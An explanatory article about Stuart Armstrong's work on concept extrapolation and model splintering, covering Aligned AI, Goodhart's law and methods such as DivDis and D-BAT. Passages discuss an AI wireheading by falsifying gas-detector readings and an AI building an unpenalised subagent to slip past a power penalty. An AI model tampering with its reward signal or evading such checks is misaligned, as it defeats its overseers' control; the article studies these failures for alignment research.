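# Stuart Armstrong's "Different perspectives on concept extrapolation" (2022)

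## The post and its nine explanations of one problem

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept, feature or goal learned in a narrow setting to new settings where its meaning is unclear. The term comes from AI alignment research, the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend. According to the OECD profile *Stuart Armstrong*, the approach originated with Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His April 2022 forum post, *Different perspectives on concept extrapolation*, explains the same problem nine times, each time for readers with a different background.

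In one of his nine cases, engineers trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It did well, but further analysis showed that it was detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. That made it useless for diagnosis, because patients with drains have already been diagnosed and the patients a hospital most needs to find don't have drains yet.

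The classifier had learned from labels, the answers that people attach to training images ("collapsed lung", "no collapsed lung"). The drain and the condition appeared together so often in those images that either could predict the label. "Has a collapsed lung" and "has a chest drain" are both candidates, concepts that fit the same training data. They rarely disagree within the training distribution, the range of situations from which the examples came, but they give opposite answers for a patient whose collapsed lung hasn't been treated. A system that acts in the world has the same problem with its reward function, the rule that scores situations or actions and so defines what the system is trained to achieve. Several candidate reward functions may agree about everything in training and disagree later. For the X-rays, Armstrong wanted a program that would produce separate detectors for collapsed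 lungs and chest drains, then ask its programmers which one they meant.

### The company behind the post

The post grew out of conversations at EAGx Oxford, an effective altruism conference where Armstrong talked to eighteen people on the Sunday. He discussed the main project of his new startup, Aligned AI, with many of them. He noticed that different explanations worked for different people, and collected those explanations in the post.

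Aligned AI was a few months old. It was incorporated on 13 December 2021 (Companies House, *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*) and launched publicly in February 2022 (EA Forum, *Aligned AI*). Armstrong co-founded it with Rebecca Gorman; *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) listed her as chief executive and him as chief technology officer. Gorman explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why they had set up a business and not a charity. She used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building, and he would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and the like would build it in. She would reply, "But what about everybody else?" She told EnSpire Oxford that the company's money came from bootstrapping and angel investors (*Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*).

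In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session that opened on 1 March 2022, Armstrong described the extrapolation of values as "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". The founders planned to start by selling alignment as a service for more limited AI systems, which helps to explain why a post about existential risk also has a pitch for investors. By 2025 they had turned to chatbots. *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) used a language model to flag one-sided emotional attachment in conversations. That November, Aligned AI was promoting a podcast that Gorman hosts.

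### Four terms

Armstrong and Gorman had at first grouped several ideas together under one name. In a companion post, *Value extrapolation, concept extrapolation, model splintering*, Armstrong and Gorman separated four:

- *Model splintering*: features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another.
- *Value splintering*: a reward function, goal or preference becomes invalid because of model splintering.
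- *Concept extrapolation*: extending a feature or concept from one model of the world to another.
- *Value extrapolation*: concept extrapolation where the concept in question is a value, a preference, a reward function or a goal.

Concept extrapolation is meant to repair model splintering, and value extrapolation to repair value splintering. Armstrong and Gorman's example is an AI rewarded for lowering the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors spread over the Earth's surface. As long as the AI leaves its reward signal alone, a high reward goes with clean air. If it learns to tamper with the signal, it can get a high reward without clean air. One could say that the link between gas and reward has broken, or the link between the reward and its signal, or that "measured concentration" no longer means what it did. They think all of these descriptions are possible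 because most of our labels refer to bundles of correlated features rather than fundamental concepts, and a label breaks down when its features stop being correlated.

The definitions cover a wide range of cases. In an interview with Filan (2022), *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gave a car painted a new colour, which is still a car, as one extreme and a change in one's whole picture of what exists as the other. He also said that an AI needs to extrapolate only the concepts closely related to human values.

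A commenter on the companion post asked how splintering differs from underspecification, the established machine-learning term for a training process that could return many predictors of similar accuracy. They may differ partly in timing. Underspecification is already there when training ends, as it was with the X-rays, while splintering happens later, when the world or the system's model of it changes and the equally good predictors start giving different results. But the two overlap a lot, and Armstrong listed several existing fields, including robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, as resources for his own.

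### The nine versions

| Audience | Example | Competing meanings | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worried about existential risk from AI | A superintelligence trained on videos of happy humans | Make humans happy; make videos of happy humans | Generate both reward functions, then get feedback or combine them cautiously |
| Philosophers | The definition of "human" | The many ways of extending the word to strange cases | Point at examples and have the AI extend the concept |
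| Engineers working on image classification | Cows on grass, camels on sand | The animal; the background | Train two classifiers that use different features |
| Engineers with current practical problems | Chest X-rays | Collapsed lung; chest drain | Generate both classifiers and ask the programmers |
| Reinforcement-learning engineers | CoinRun, a game whose coin is always at the right-hand end | Reach the coin; reach the right-hand end | Generate both reward functions, then choose or satisfy both |
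| Investors | Shop cameras that look for shoplifters | Shoplifting; racial group; style of clothes | Separate the classifiers and have the system ask about its purpose |
| Alignment researchers | A penalty on an AI for gaining power | The formula; the intuitive idea of power | Extend the idea, not the formula |
| Users of GPT-3 | A sentence with each word spelt backwards | Carry on with reversed-looking text; finish the sentence sensibly, in reverse | Extend the goal of sensible completion (no method given) |
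| People interested in how humans extend their own values | A well-behaved child who grows up | Lawful; good | Have an AI extend values at least as well as people do |

Armstrong sees these as aspects of one phenomenon. Some rows fit that view less well than others, and the three cases below fit it imperfectly in different ways.

The philosophers' version is about defining "human". Philosophers have tried to do this since antiquity, when someone proposed "featherless bipeds with broad flat nails", but none of their definitions holds in every possible world. Instead of defining the term, Armstrong suggests pointing at all the people now living, saying "these are humans", and instructing the AI to extrapolate. The examples can also convey finer judgments. He suggests that brain-dead people have many human features but are not full humans, and that apes are not human but are closer to it than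 ants. The more of these intuitions the examples capture, the better.

Much depends on his proviso that the AI must extrapolate the concept better than people could, because pointing does not settle which features matter. Armstrong has illustrated this elsewhere with a rule that merely separates dogs from everything else in one environment. In a larger environment, the same rule may count black rocks as dogs and leave out white poodles. Some cases may also have no answer for the AI to find. He told Filan that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is fairly clear, and that the fiercest fights are over embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept would be much harder to apply. He considered drawing the boundary generously, and also not creating the difficult cases at all, so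 that the concept would not have to settle them.

The investors' version is closer to the X-ray example. A retail chain trains its cameras to spot shoplifters, using examples from its own databases. Those examples correlate with other things, so the chain may end up with a classifier for race or for certain styles of clothes. Armstrong says this would be a disaster because it would cause a scandal and because the system would not catch shoplifters. He wants the system to form separate classifiers for "shoplifter", "racial group" and "style of clothes", then find out which one it is meant to use through active learning, a method in which the system chooses questions to ask people.

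In the shoplifting example, unlike the X-ray one, the labels may be skewed, because a shop's database records the people its staff caught. If guards watched one group more closely than others, "someone our guards would stop" fits the labels better than "shoplifter" does, and a method that keeps only concepts that fit perfectly could discard the right one. Armstrong acknowledged a similar problem with reward in the interview. He said that a hypothesis about the recorded signal always explains the training data best, because it fits perfectly, and that the intended meaning ranks somewhere below it. He believed it would not be far below, but said he had not proven this.

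The GPT-3 example is the most dated of the nine and the weakest. GPT-3 was a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Armstrong and his colleagues gave it the prompt "ehT niar ni niapS syats ylniam ni eht", which is "The rain in Spain stays mainly in the" with each word reversed. The right continuation is "nialp". GPT-3 picked up the backwards spelling but did not finish the sentence in a way that made sense to a human reader. Armstrong took this as a failure to extend its goal to a new kind of text, but it may just as well have been a failure of skill. GPT-3 processed text in chunks that were often several letters long, which makes spelling backwards difficult, and the wrong answer alone can't show which explanation is true. Today's leading models complete phrases like this correctly. The weakness faded as models became more capable, which is some evidence for the skill explanation.

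### Candidates first, choice second

Armstrong divides concept extrapolation into two steps, diversify and disambiguate, whose names he borrows from a machine-learning paper. The first step generates several candidates that fit the training data. The second chooses among them, for instance by asking a person, or combines them in a conservative mix, a goal that requires an agent to do reasonably well according to every candidate.

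Armstrong concentrates on the first step, partly because choosing between candidates depends on it. Nobody can pick the collapsed-lung detector if the program has only produced a chest-drain detector. When Filan asked what people misunderstood about the work, Armstrong said many thought it relied on human feedback to settle the ambiguity. He called asking a human a "practical stopgap" for current systems that would ultimately not work. The larger challenge, he said, was to have the right extrapolation among the candidates. If an AI already had both happy humans and videos of happy humans as candidates, most of the problem was already solved. Ordinary machine learning usually generates a single candidate, and ensemble methods (which train several models on the same task) generate a few more. Bayesian methods generate a huge number, but they start from a prior, a weighting of the hypotheses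 fixed in advance, and he thought that was "a bit of a cheat" here.

His other reason is that the second step may have no right answer. He asks in the post what the correct extrapolation of "liberty" is. Even concepts from physics can have more than one extrapolation. He told Filan that the old notion of temperature has led both to a quantity defined by energy and entropy and to the study of how heat feels, and that both come directly from "it feels hot today". An AI that must choose one extrapolation of "liberty" and discard the rest could go wrong however good its list of candidates was.

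Choosing between extrapolations is still hard. Filan objected that a system would also have to filter out crazy extrapolations, and Armstrong agreed that having two tidy candidates was a simplification. A commenter on the post was cautiously optimistic about generating hypotheses and detecting when they conflict, but much less sure what should happen next. With an image classifier, one can show somebody some pictures, but in a very capable future AI, the two concepts that diverge might be too abstract and complicated for anyone to inspect. The AI could use its intelligence to work out how to ask, but it would first have to want to know what the human meant, so asking would not safeguard that part of its motivation.

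### How readers received it

Readers had raised broader doubts a few weeks earlier, in comments on Armstrong's *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022). One who knew his work well downvoted the announcement because it did not say what had changed to make the problem look solvable. Armstrong answered that the problem was central to alignment in a way that other approaches were not, and that he and his colleagues had succeeded in generating some key concepts. His answer gives a reason to work on the problem but falls short of the breakthrough the reader was asking about.

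Another reader could not see how concept extrapolation differed from coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's much older proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were wiser. Armstrong's reply is the clearest short statement of what he thought was new. Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates the person and derives values from the idealised person, whereas Armstrong's extends features and concepts from one model to another. This process can begin without any knowledge of human psychology, or even that humans exist.

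A third reader asked how anyone would know that the problem was solved. Armstrong compared this to asking NASA in 1968 how it knew it could land on the moon. Engineers had solved many of the component problems, tested what they could, and had theory to cover the rest. His criteria for value extrapolation included success wherever full testing was possible, strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations, and failed attempts to break the method. The reader found most of this unoriginal and doubted that the theoretical part was tractable. Armstrong conceded that the list was not very novel.

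The post itself had a warmer reception. LessWrong, a forum that shares many of its posts with the AI Alignment Forum, holds a yearly review in which members look back at older work. In the 2022 Review, one member gave this post their highest vote. They wrote that they would be sad to see a compilation of that year's progress in alignment that left out concept extrapolation, and that this post seemed "the best introduction" to it. They added that "concept extrapolation" was one of the few alignment terms they used often that was neither old nor their own invention.

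## How concepts break down when the world or the model changes

Concept extrapolation is a way to repair model splintering, a problem that Armstrong argued in 2020 ran through nearly all of AI safety. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping. That worked because a stopped heart came with the other features of death, such as the person never responding again and their brain starting to decay. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death instead, and if anyone learns to rebuild brains, that definition will have to change too.

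### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong wanted a definition of "model" loose enough to cover physics, machine learning and everyday thought. His has three parts, written M = (F, E, Q):

- F is a set of features, the properties that the model keeps track of, such as temperature or mass.
- E is a set of environments, the situations in which the model should hold. For Newton's mechanics, E leaves out extreme speeds and extreme gravity.
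- Q is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of some facts given others.

One model refines another if it covers at least the same environments and does better by some standard, such as accuracy. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and treats all gases alike. Van der Waals's equation refines the law by also accounting for the space the molecules fill, which differs from gas to gas. "A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" is one environment in the old model but several in the new one, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen.

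Splitting an environment leaves some goals intact. For example, "Keep the tank below ten atmospheres" still applies, because pressure is still a feature. Armstrong calls a new version of a reward function a refactoring if it agrees with the old version wherever the two models overlap, though it can give any score elsewhere. A refinement splinters the reward function when it leaves no single natural refactoring, so that several reasonable versions disagree about the new environments.

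An ontology crisis is more drastic, because the things that a goal refers to are missing from the new model. Ancient Greek physics explained the world through elements such as air and fire. Armstrong said on AXRP, Filan's podcast, that these have no real successor in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink has survived. After switching to modern physics, an AI told to increase the amount of elemental fire would predict better but no longer have a goal. *Concept extrapolation*, the introduction to Armstrong's collected posts, gives the more worrying example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. An AI that only has to predict things can drop a concept that is no longer useful. But an AI with human values, Armstrong wrote in *Value generalisation 2* (2026), has to keep something in the role of "human" even if the concept no longer helps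 it predict.

The formalism is unfinished. Armstrong wrote in the slides for a talk, *“Generalised” models*, that features fit poorly into its mathematics, that improvements to Q don't fit at all, and that the transitions between models are "not so easy to understand". The last is a particular problem because the formalism was meant to help people understand those transitions. Armstrong told Filan that he didn't know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool.

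### How many rules fit the same examples

Armstrong's main worked example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles bleggs, which are blue, furry, egg-shaped objects that glow in the dark and contain vanadium, and rubes, which are red, smooth, dark cubes that contain palladium. Suppose a sorting robot sees only colour and shape, and every object in its training data is a blue egg or a red cube. Red eggs and blue cubes could each be classed as bleggs or rubes, so four rules fit the training data perfectly.

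| Object | In training? | Rube = red | Rube = cube | Rube = red and cube | Rube = red or cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | Yes | Rube | Rube | Rube | Rube |
| Blue egg | Yes | Blegg | Blegg | Blegg | Blegg |
| Red egg | No | Rube | Blegg | Blegg | Rube |
| Blue cube | No | Blegg | Rube | Blegg | Rube |

The number of rules that fit the training data grows quickly with the number of features. With texture as a third feature, there are eight combinations, and training covers two. A rule can classify each of the other six either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. If the robot tracks colour, shape, texture, glow and metal, more than a billion rules fit. More blue eggs and red cubes won't eliminate any of them.

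Reward functions have even more freedom, because they can weight the features. One of Armstrong's examples gives 1 point for being a cube and half a point each for being smooth and dark, and subtracts 1 point for being red. A rube scores 1 and a blegg scores 0, as the human trainer intended, even though the function penalises red, the colour of rubes. The function also works in some unfamiliar situations. If the robot glimpses only a patch of red, it uses Q to infer that the object is a smooth, dark cube, and treats it as a rube. But the function goes wrong when the robot meets smooth, dark, blue cubes, because they score 2 each, more than a rube.

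The labels alone don't restrict the rules enough, so Armstrong requires a refactoring to be "natural", by which he roughly means simple. Without this requirement, every change would splinter every reward, because a rule like "count the red objects, except for that one" always fits. But simplicity can exclude the right rule. One reader imagined that the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The robot should leave those two alone, but a preference for simple rules would exclude such an arbitrary exception.

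Filan pressed Armstrong on a similar case. Someone wants a high bank balance, but all their behaviour so far also fits the goal of a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Armstrong answered that complexity counts against the odd goal, though he didn't want to rely on this too much. He put more weight on the facts that human values don't generally flip for no reason and that people would say, if asked, that they didn't want theirs to. The case against the odd goal therefore rests partly on knowledge of human values, which the AI is supposed to be extending.

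### The next model or the ideal one

Much theoretical work on AI starts from an ideal reasoner and treats practical systems as approximations of it. AIXI, for example, is a theoretical agent that weighs up every computable hypothesis about its observations. Armstrong thought the step from one imperfect model to the next deserved more attention, for these reasons:

1. Nobody has a complete moral system that they could program. Moral realists hope to discover one and non-realists hope to construct one, but until somebody succeeds there is nothing to approximate.
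2. People manage without one. They begin with firm intuitions about loosely defined things and work out what to do when those things come apart.
3. An AI needs to act well only in the situations it meets. A morality for every possible universe is harder to find than one for ours.
4. An ideal can also be too narrow. If physics turned out to allow time travel, an ideal that ruled it out would fail, while a method for handling transitions might still work.
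5. Ideal reasoners don't register that anything special has happened. When evidence for quantum mechanics arrives, AIXI shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. Nothing marks the moment as a good one to ask a person or to be careful.

The last reason seems the most useful in practice, because it can be used to decide when an AI should slow down. The first reason supports a weaker conclusion than Armstrong drew from it, because a method for extending values also needs a standard for what counts as a good extension.

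He later added that this approach could make use of imperfect methods. In the usual picture, alignment is a dam holding back the AI's growing power. A method that works in one environment fails in some later one, and two leaky methods together still leak. A method for managing transitions, by contrast, might work at the first change of environment and again at the millionth. Two partial methods might also cover a case that neither covers alone. For example, if a good thing for two beings is worth twice as much as for one under one principle, and a human's happiness is worth ten times a dog's under another, then together the principles rank the happiness of two humans (20) above 19 times that happiness for a dog (19). Armstrong said he was only illustrating a different dynamic, and wasn't arguing there that concept extrapolation was necessary, sufficient or even useful.

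I'd expect errors to accumulate over a million transitions, and Armstrong's own formalism shows one way that they could.

 

Suppose that every red object in training is a cube and that the AI tracks only colour. When the AI moves into the wider world, still tracking only colour, its reward for counting red objects carries over. When it later starts to track shape as well, the reward is still for counting red objects, so neither step causes splintering. But comparing the training data directly with the final model shows that the original reward might have been for counting cubes. Armstrong concluded that an AI should check for splintering against its original training model, not just against the previous step.

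A commenter objected that Armstrong had conflated leaving the training distribution with splintering, which the commenter saw as the result of a learning system changing its own model. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs will learn to tell them apart by colour. When it is shown a white cat, it has left its training distribution, but its features and probabilities haven't changed. Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since lessons from one case may apply to the other. The commenter replied that the two problems are prevented differently. One would improve the training environment or detect the unfamiliar input in the cat case, but change how the system revises its model in the case of splintering. They agreed that the remedies afterwards might be much the same. Armstrong was mostly interested in remedies that the agent could apply itself, ideally without anyone switching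 it off, so the objection doesn't undermine his project, though it weakens his claim to have found a single problem.

### Goodhart's law

In both cases, the world or the model changes for reasons unrelated to the goal. Goodhart's law adds that pursuing a goal can itself cause the change. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version, which *Against Proxy* (2026) repeats, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links the law to training distributions, since optimising an AI's behaviour against a learned reward function in effect moves that behaviour away from the data the reward function was learned from.

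A reader of Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* gave an example in which your true goal is x + 2y, but you maximise only x because y has always been 10 and you have never noticed that it matters. At the start x is 2 and the true score is 22. You raise x to 10 and the score rises to 30. But x and y draw on the same resources and can't add up to more than 20, so from here each extra unit of x reduces y by one. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and the true score is 20, lower than at the start, even though nobody tampered with anything.

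Armstrong's post asks how much an AI could gain just from knowing that the law exists. Call the true goal U, the measure V and the difference W, so that U = V + W. If the AI thinks W is as likely to point one way as the other, the uncertainty cancels out and it maximises V regardless. But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually mean something stronger, that maximising V does worse on U than some default policy would. In symbols, with π₀ for the default policy and π\* for the policy that maximises V:

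U(π\*) < U(π₀), and therefore W(π₀) − W(π\*) > V(π\*) − V(π₀).

The right-hand side can't be negative, because π\* is the best policy for V. That rules out many possible versions of W, and the AI no longer simply maximises V. But a commenter pointed out that unless the AI knows more about W, it can find a very different policy that also scores very high on V and that the inequality doesn't apply to.

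Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, had made the bolder claim that when a goal is hard to define, people can give an AI their best guess along with an account of how unsure they are. A company's owners and managers have a different problem. They know roughly what success is, but it is hard to measure, so they use the share price. In Armstrong's AI example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag. It loses a point per turn and 100 points for running over a baby, so it avoids the babies and smashes the vases. Suppose it instead treats the baby as one example of things it shouldn't crush, and estimates that one in six unknown objects matters, at a tenth of a baby's value. It then takes a nine-turn route over two objects, with an expected loss of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points. If it sees that people keep underestimating how many objects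 they care about, it can raise the estimate and take a safer route.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that this sort of uncertainty doesn't fully overcome Goodhart's law, and withdrew a similar claim of his own. Armstrong later accepted a limit too, writing in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that the problem "will always remain" if we miss some of the key variables. The robot on the grid did well because someone had already specified that objects were the kind of thing to be careful with.

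### The gas detectors and the penalty on power

An AI rewarded for low readings on carbon dioxide detectors can go wrong in at least three ways. It could falsify the readings, which is wireheading (manipulating its own reward signal). It could clean only the air around the detectors. Or it could actually remove all the carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, which would kill the plants. In the first two cases, the readings no longer reflect how much carbon dioxide is in the atmosphere. In the third, the readings are accurate, but the goal leaves out a variable.

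Armstrong's formalism handles the falsified readings best. If the AI's model has separate features for the gas and for the detector signal, it can find environments where they differ, conclude that its reward has splintered, and ask for help. He told Filan there was about a 40% chance that some formula defines wireheading clearly enough to exclude it, perhaps as the AI taking control of a small part of the world when the reward was about a much larger part. The commenter with the cat example had suggested another safeguard, which was to define rewards only on sensor readings and commands to the machine's own parts, since those features survive any change of model. That would prevent an ontology crisis, but here it would make the detector reading the official goal. The plants are a harder case for the formalism, since the AI would have to notice that something absent from its reward mattered.

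Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, tries to limit the damage whatever the goal is. It penalises an AI for actions that change its power:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q(R′, s, a) − Q(R′, s, ∅)|

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and ∅ means doing nothing. R′ is one of a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand in for goals the AI might have had. Q (not the probability distribution above) is the total R′ reward the AI could expect if it took the action and then did its best to maximise R′. The formula adds up how much the action changes Q for each auxiliary function compared with doing nothing, counting gains and losses alike. If the AI could expect rewards of 10 and 4 under two auxiliary functions after doing nothing, and 16 and 9 after seizing a factory, the penalty is 6 + 5 = 11.

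The penalty's weakness is that it measures only what the AI itself could achieve. In *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful, Armstrong argued that an AI can often build a second agent without triggering the penalty. The second agent has no penalty, and it can gain power while keeping the first agent's prospects where they would have been if the first agent had done nothing. The formula then registers little or no change. A reader who summarised the argument for a newsletter wasn't sure how tightly this requirement would constrain the second agent. Still, the formula and the ordinary idea of power agree in familiar situations but differ here, as the stopped heart and death did. Armstrong wanted an AI that could extend the idea of power to cases like this.

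Armstrong doubted that any formula could control side effects without some grasp of what things mean to people. An AI next to a conveyor belt should leave the sushi for people to eat, but should lift off a vase before it falls and breaks, even though an object leaves the belt in both cases. By 2026 he was arguing, in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, that most alignment failures were failures to generalise values. That may be right, but he had warned in his 2020 account that a cure for everything cures nothing. So far, "extend the idea of power" also describes only what the AI should do, not how to do it.

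### Preferences that don't exist yet

In the gas detector example, people know what they want. Other cases are harder because people's own concepts have split. A well-behaved child learns, usually in early adolescence, that "lawful" and "good" are different, and has to decide how to behave when they conflict. Adults probably made this harder by calling the child "good" for being well behaved. Honour once seemed a single thing to people who cared about it, but has since split into reputation, integrity, chastity, vengeance and more. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Homer had programmed an ancient AI to increase people's honour, and suspects that "happiness" will split in the same way.

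Armstrong's favourite future case is a humanoid race engineered to want very strongly to be slaves, but not to enjoy it. Respect for what people want favours letting them be slaves, while concern for their welfare and opposition to slavery favour preventing it. Asking more people more questions would produce answers, but those answers may not reflect any settled preference.

Armstrong distinguishes this from preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail, where more feedback does help. Both appear in his story of an AI chief executive, trained to maximise a company's share price, that makes semi-sentient teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only ones and gain great prestige from them. What the shareholders already value determines whether that makes up for their lost shares.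 But most people haven't considered whether it was right to create the bears, and Armstrong thinks their answers might depend on which comparison occurs to them first, perhaps pets or servants.

An AI can test its model of gases by observing gases. According to *Value generalisation 2*, values have no such ground truth, so observation can't show whether an answer to a new question about them is correct. Some alignment researchers disagree, and think that "human values" refers to a definite pattern in the world, much as "tree" does. But if a person would count logs as trees after one upbringing and not after another, the two versions of that person may have different concepts, rather than approximating one real concept.

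Armstrong's example of success is legal equality. People's natural feelings about fairness are strong but depend heavily on how one tells the story. Societies distilled some of these feelings into equality before the law and left others aside. He sees a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, even though this conflicts with what the phrase's writers intended. He also says that if we started again from the same feelings, we might not arrive at anything close to what we have. The people who call this a success hold the values it produced, while someone from an honour culture might see only loss in the modern meaning of honour.

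One could appeal to people's standards for changing their minds, such as consistency or a wish not to be manipulated. These rule out some extensions of a concept, and Armstrong is confident that statues of happy people shouldn't count as happiness. But *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* notes that the standards of consistency can themselves be unsettled when a concept reaches unfamiliar cases, and Armstrong told Filan much the same about what counts as extrapolating "well". That leaves a range of acceptable extensions, which he says is his aim.

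In the comments on his 2019 post, Armstrong said that some of the fuzziness in human values would remain even if one knew everything about the universe and human brains. Wei Dai, a longstanding contributor to the forum, replied that an AI with a permanently fuzzy goal might use vast resources on values that people could have had but don't. It might also obstruct people who tried to work out their values for themselves, because their conclusions could then differ from its goal. Armstrong was willing to accept a known loss to avoid the likelier disaster of maximising the wrong thing, especially since he thinks that extra resources add less and less to what people value.

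## Learning several concepts that fit the same data

If a program is trained to tell photographs of cows on grass from photographs of camels on sand, "cow or camel" and "grass or sand" both sort the photographs perfectly. Armstrong calls for a program that learns both distinctions as separate classifiers, without anyone labelling the animals or the backgrounds. The example comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which presents DivDis, a method designed for this problem. Once a program has both classifiers, the label on a single photograph of a cow in the desert shows which one people meant.

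Ordinary training doesn't teach a network several concepts that fit the same data. It adjusts the network until it makes few errors on the labelled examples. A network that has learned to classify animal photos by their backgrounds makes almost none, so training doesn't lead it to learn about the animals as well. Networks also tend to learn the simplest useful feature. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, report that this simplicity bias can be so extreme that a network may rely on the simplest feature alone even when a more complex one predicts the labels better. Training several networks and comparing them helps little, because they all share the bias.

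In an old and probably untrue story, a Pentagon tank detector learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead of detecting tanks. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated this failure in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* by training an image classifier on tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. It separated the training images perfectly but did poorly on new images where brightness and tanks went together less often. Aligned AI's software then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels, and picked out the new images on which the two disagreed most. From the two most extreme images, a person could see that one classifier was detecting brightness and the other tanks. A reader who asked how the software worked was told that a forthcoming paper would explain it.

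### What unlabelled images add

The tank software needed the new images, even though nobody had labelled them. Armstrong explained why to Filan with a simpler task. Each picture shows one digit above another, and the training set contains only a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", and a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features here, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a network could use the upper left curve of one zero, or any other fragment, and Armstrong counted hundreds of such features. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one and a one above a zero, the useful split is between top and bottom. If they instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful split is between different features. Armstrong said he learned this from working on image classification.

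Lee and colleagues make this precise by treating two classifiers as the same if they give the same answers on every unlabelled image. With n unlabelled images and yes-or-no answers, that leaves at most 2ⁿ different candidates. That number is still enormous, but an algorithm can compare classifiers by their answers on these images and ignore any other differences.

The features that get separated depend on what the network learns easily as well as on the unlabelled images. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) kept the labelled data fixed and changed the unlabelled data. They could make one type of network learn the intended feature while another did no better than guessing, and could also produce the reverse. On standard tests, using the second-best network design instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage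 points.

### Independence or disagreement

DivDis trains a single network with several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a classifier. Every head learns to predict the labels. On the unlabelled images, DivDis also penalises mutual information, a measure of how much one head's answers reveal about another's:

L = D( p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) ‖ p(ŷ₁) × p(ŷ₂) )

Here ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the answers of two heads. The first term in the brackets is how often each pair of answers occurs, and the second is how often it would occur if the heads were independent. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the two and is zero only when they match.

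The mutual-information penalty applies when one head's answers help predict another's, even if the two always disagree. Simply rewarding different answers would be easier, but two heads could then get the reward by using the same feature and giving opposite answers on every new image. An extra term discourages a head from giving every new image the same label.

DivDis has a person label the images on which its heads differ most, then keeps the most accurate head. In tests where the labels and the misleading feature matched perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128.

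D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, rewards disagreement directly. It trains one classifier in the usual way and then trains another to fit the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on new images:

A = −log( p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0) )

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers give different answers, where p₁(0) is the first classifier's probability for label 0, and so on. The worst-case argument for this is that nobody knows the right labels for the new images, so the second classifier should differ from the first as much as the training labels allow. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both classifiers at once, but found it unstable.

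Each method makes an assumption about the mix rate, the share of new images on which the intended concepts disagree. Two independent classifiers that each answer "cow" half the time disagree on half the images. If each answers "cow" 80% of the time, they disagree on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proved that DivDis's penalty is zero for the right pair of concepts only when they disagree at the rate independence implies, and that D-BAT's is zero only when every new image is a conflict, such as a cow on sand. D-BAT therefore pushes one of its classifiers to call even an ordinary cow on grass a camel.

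The assumptions matter in practice. Benoit and colleagues tested both methods on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a car or a truck. D-BAT did best when every unlabelled picture was a conflict, and DivDis did best when half were. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other rates. Training more than two classifiers, to make it more likely that one would be right, brought no meaningful improvement.

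### HappyFaces

Neither rate suits a system that meets its first few unfamiliar cases. In 2022, Aligned AI published HappyFaces, a benchmark meant to encourage methods that could work with few conflicts. Its images are faces with a word written across them, in three data sets:

- The labelled set contains smiling faces marked "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces marked "SAD".
- The unlabelled set adds some conflicts, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". Its mix rate varies from test to test, and the algorithm isn't told what it is.
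- The validation set contains all four combinations and measures how well the algorithm has learned two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words.

Armstrong described the task to Filan as a toy version of wireheading. An AI rewarded for producing "happy" images might learn to write "HAPPY" over unsmiling faces. If it has both classifiers, it can ask a person about one such image. It can then learn from the answer which goal it should have had, which is more useful than a label for one image.

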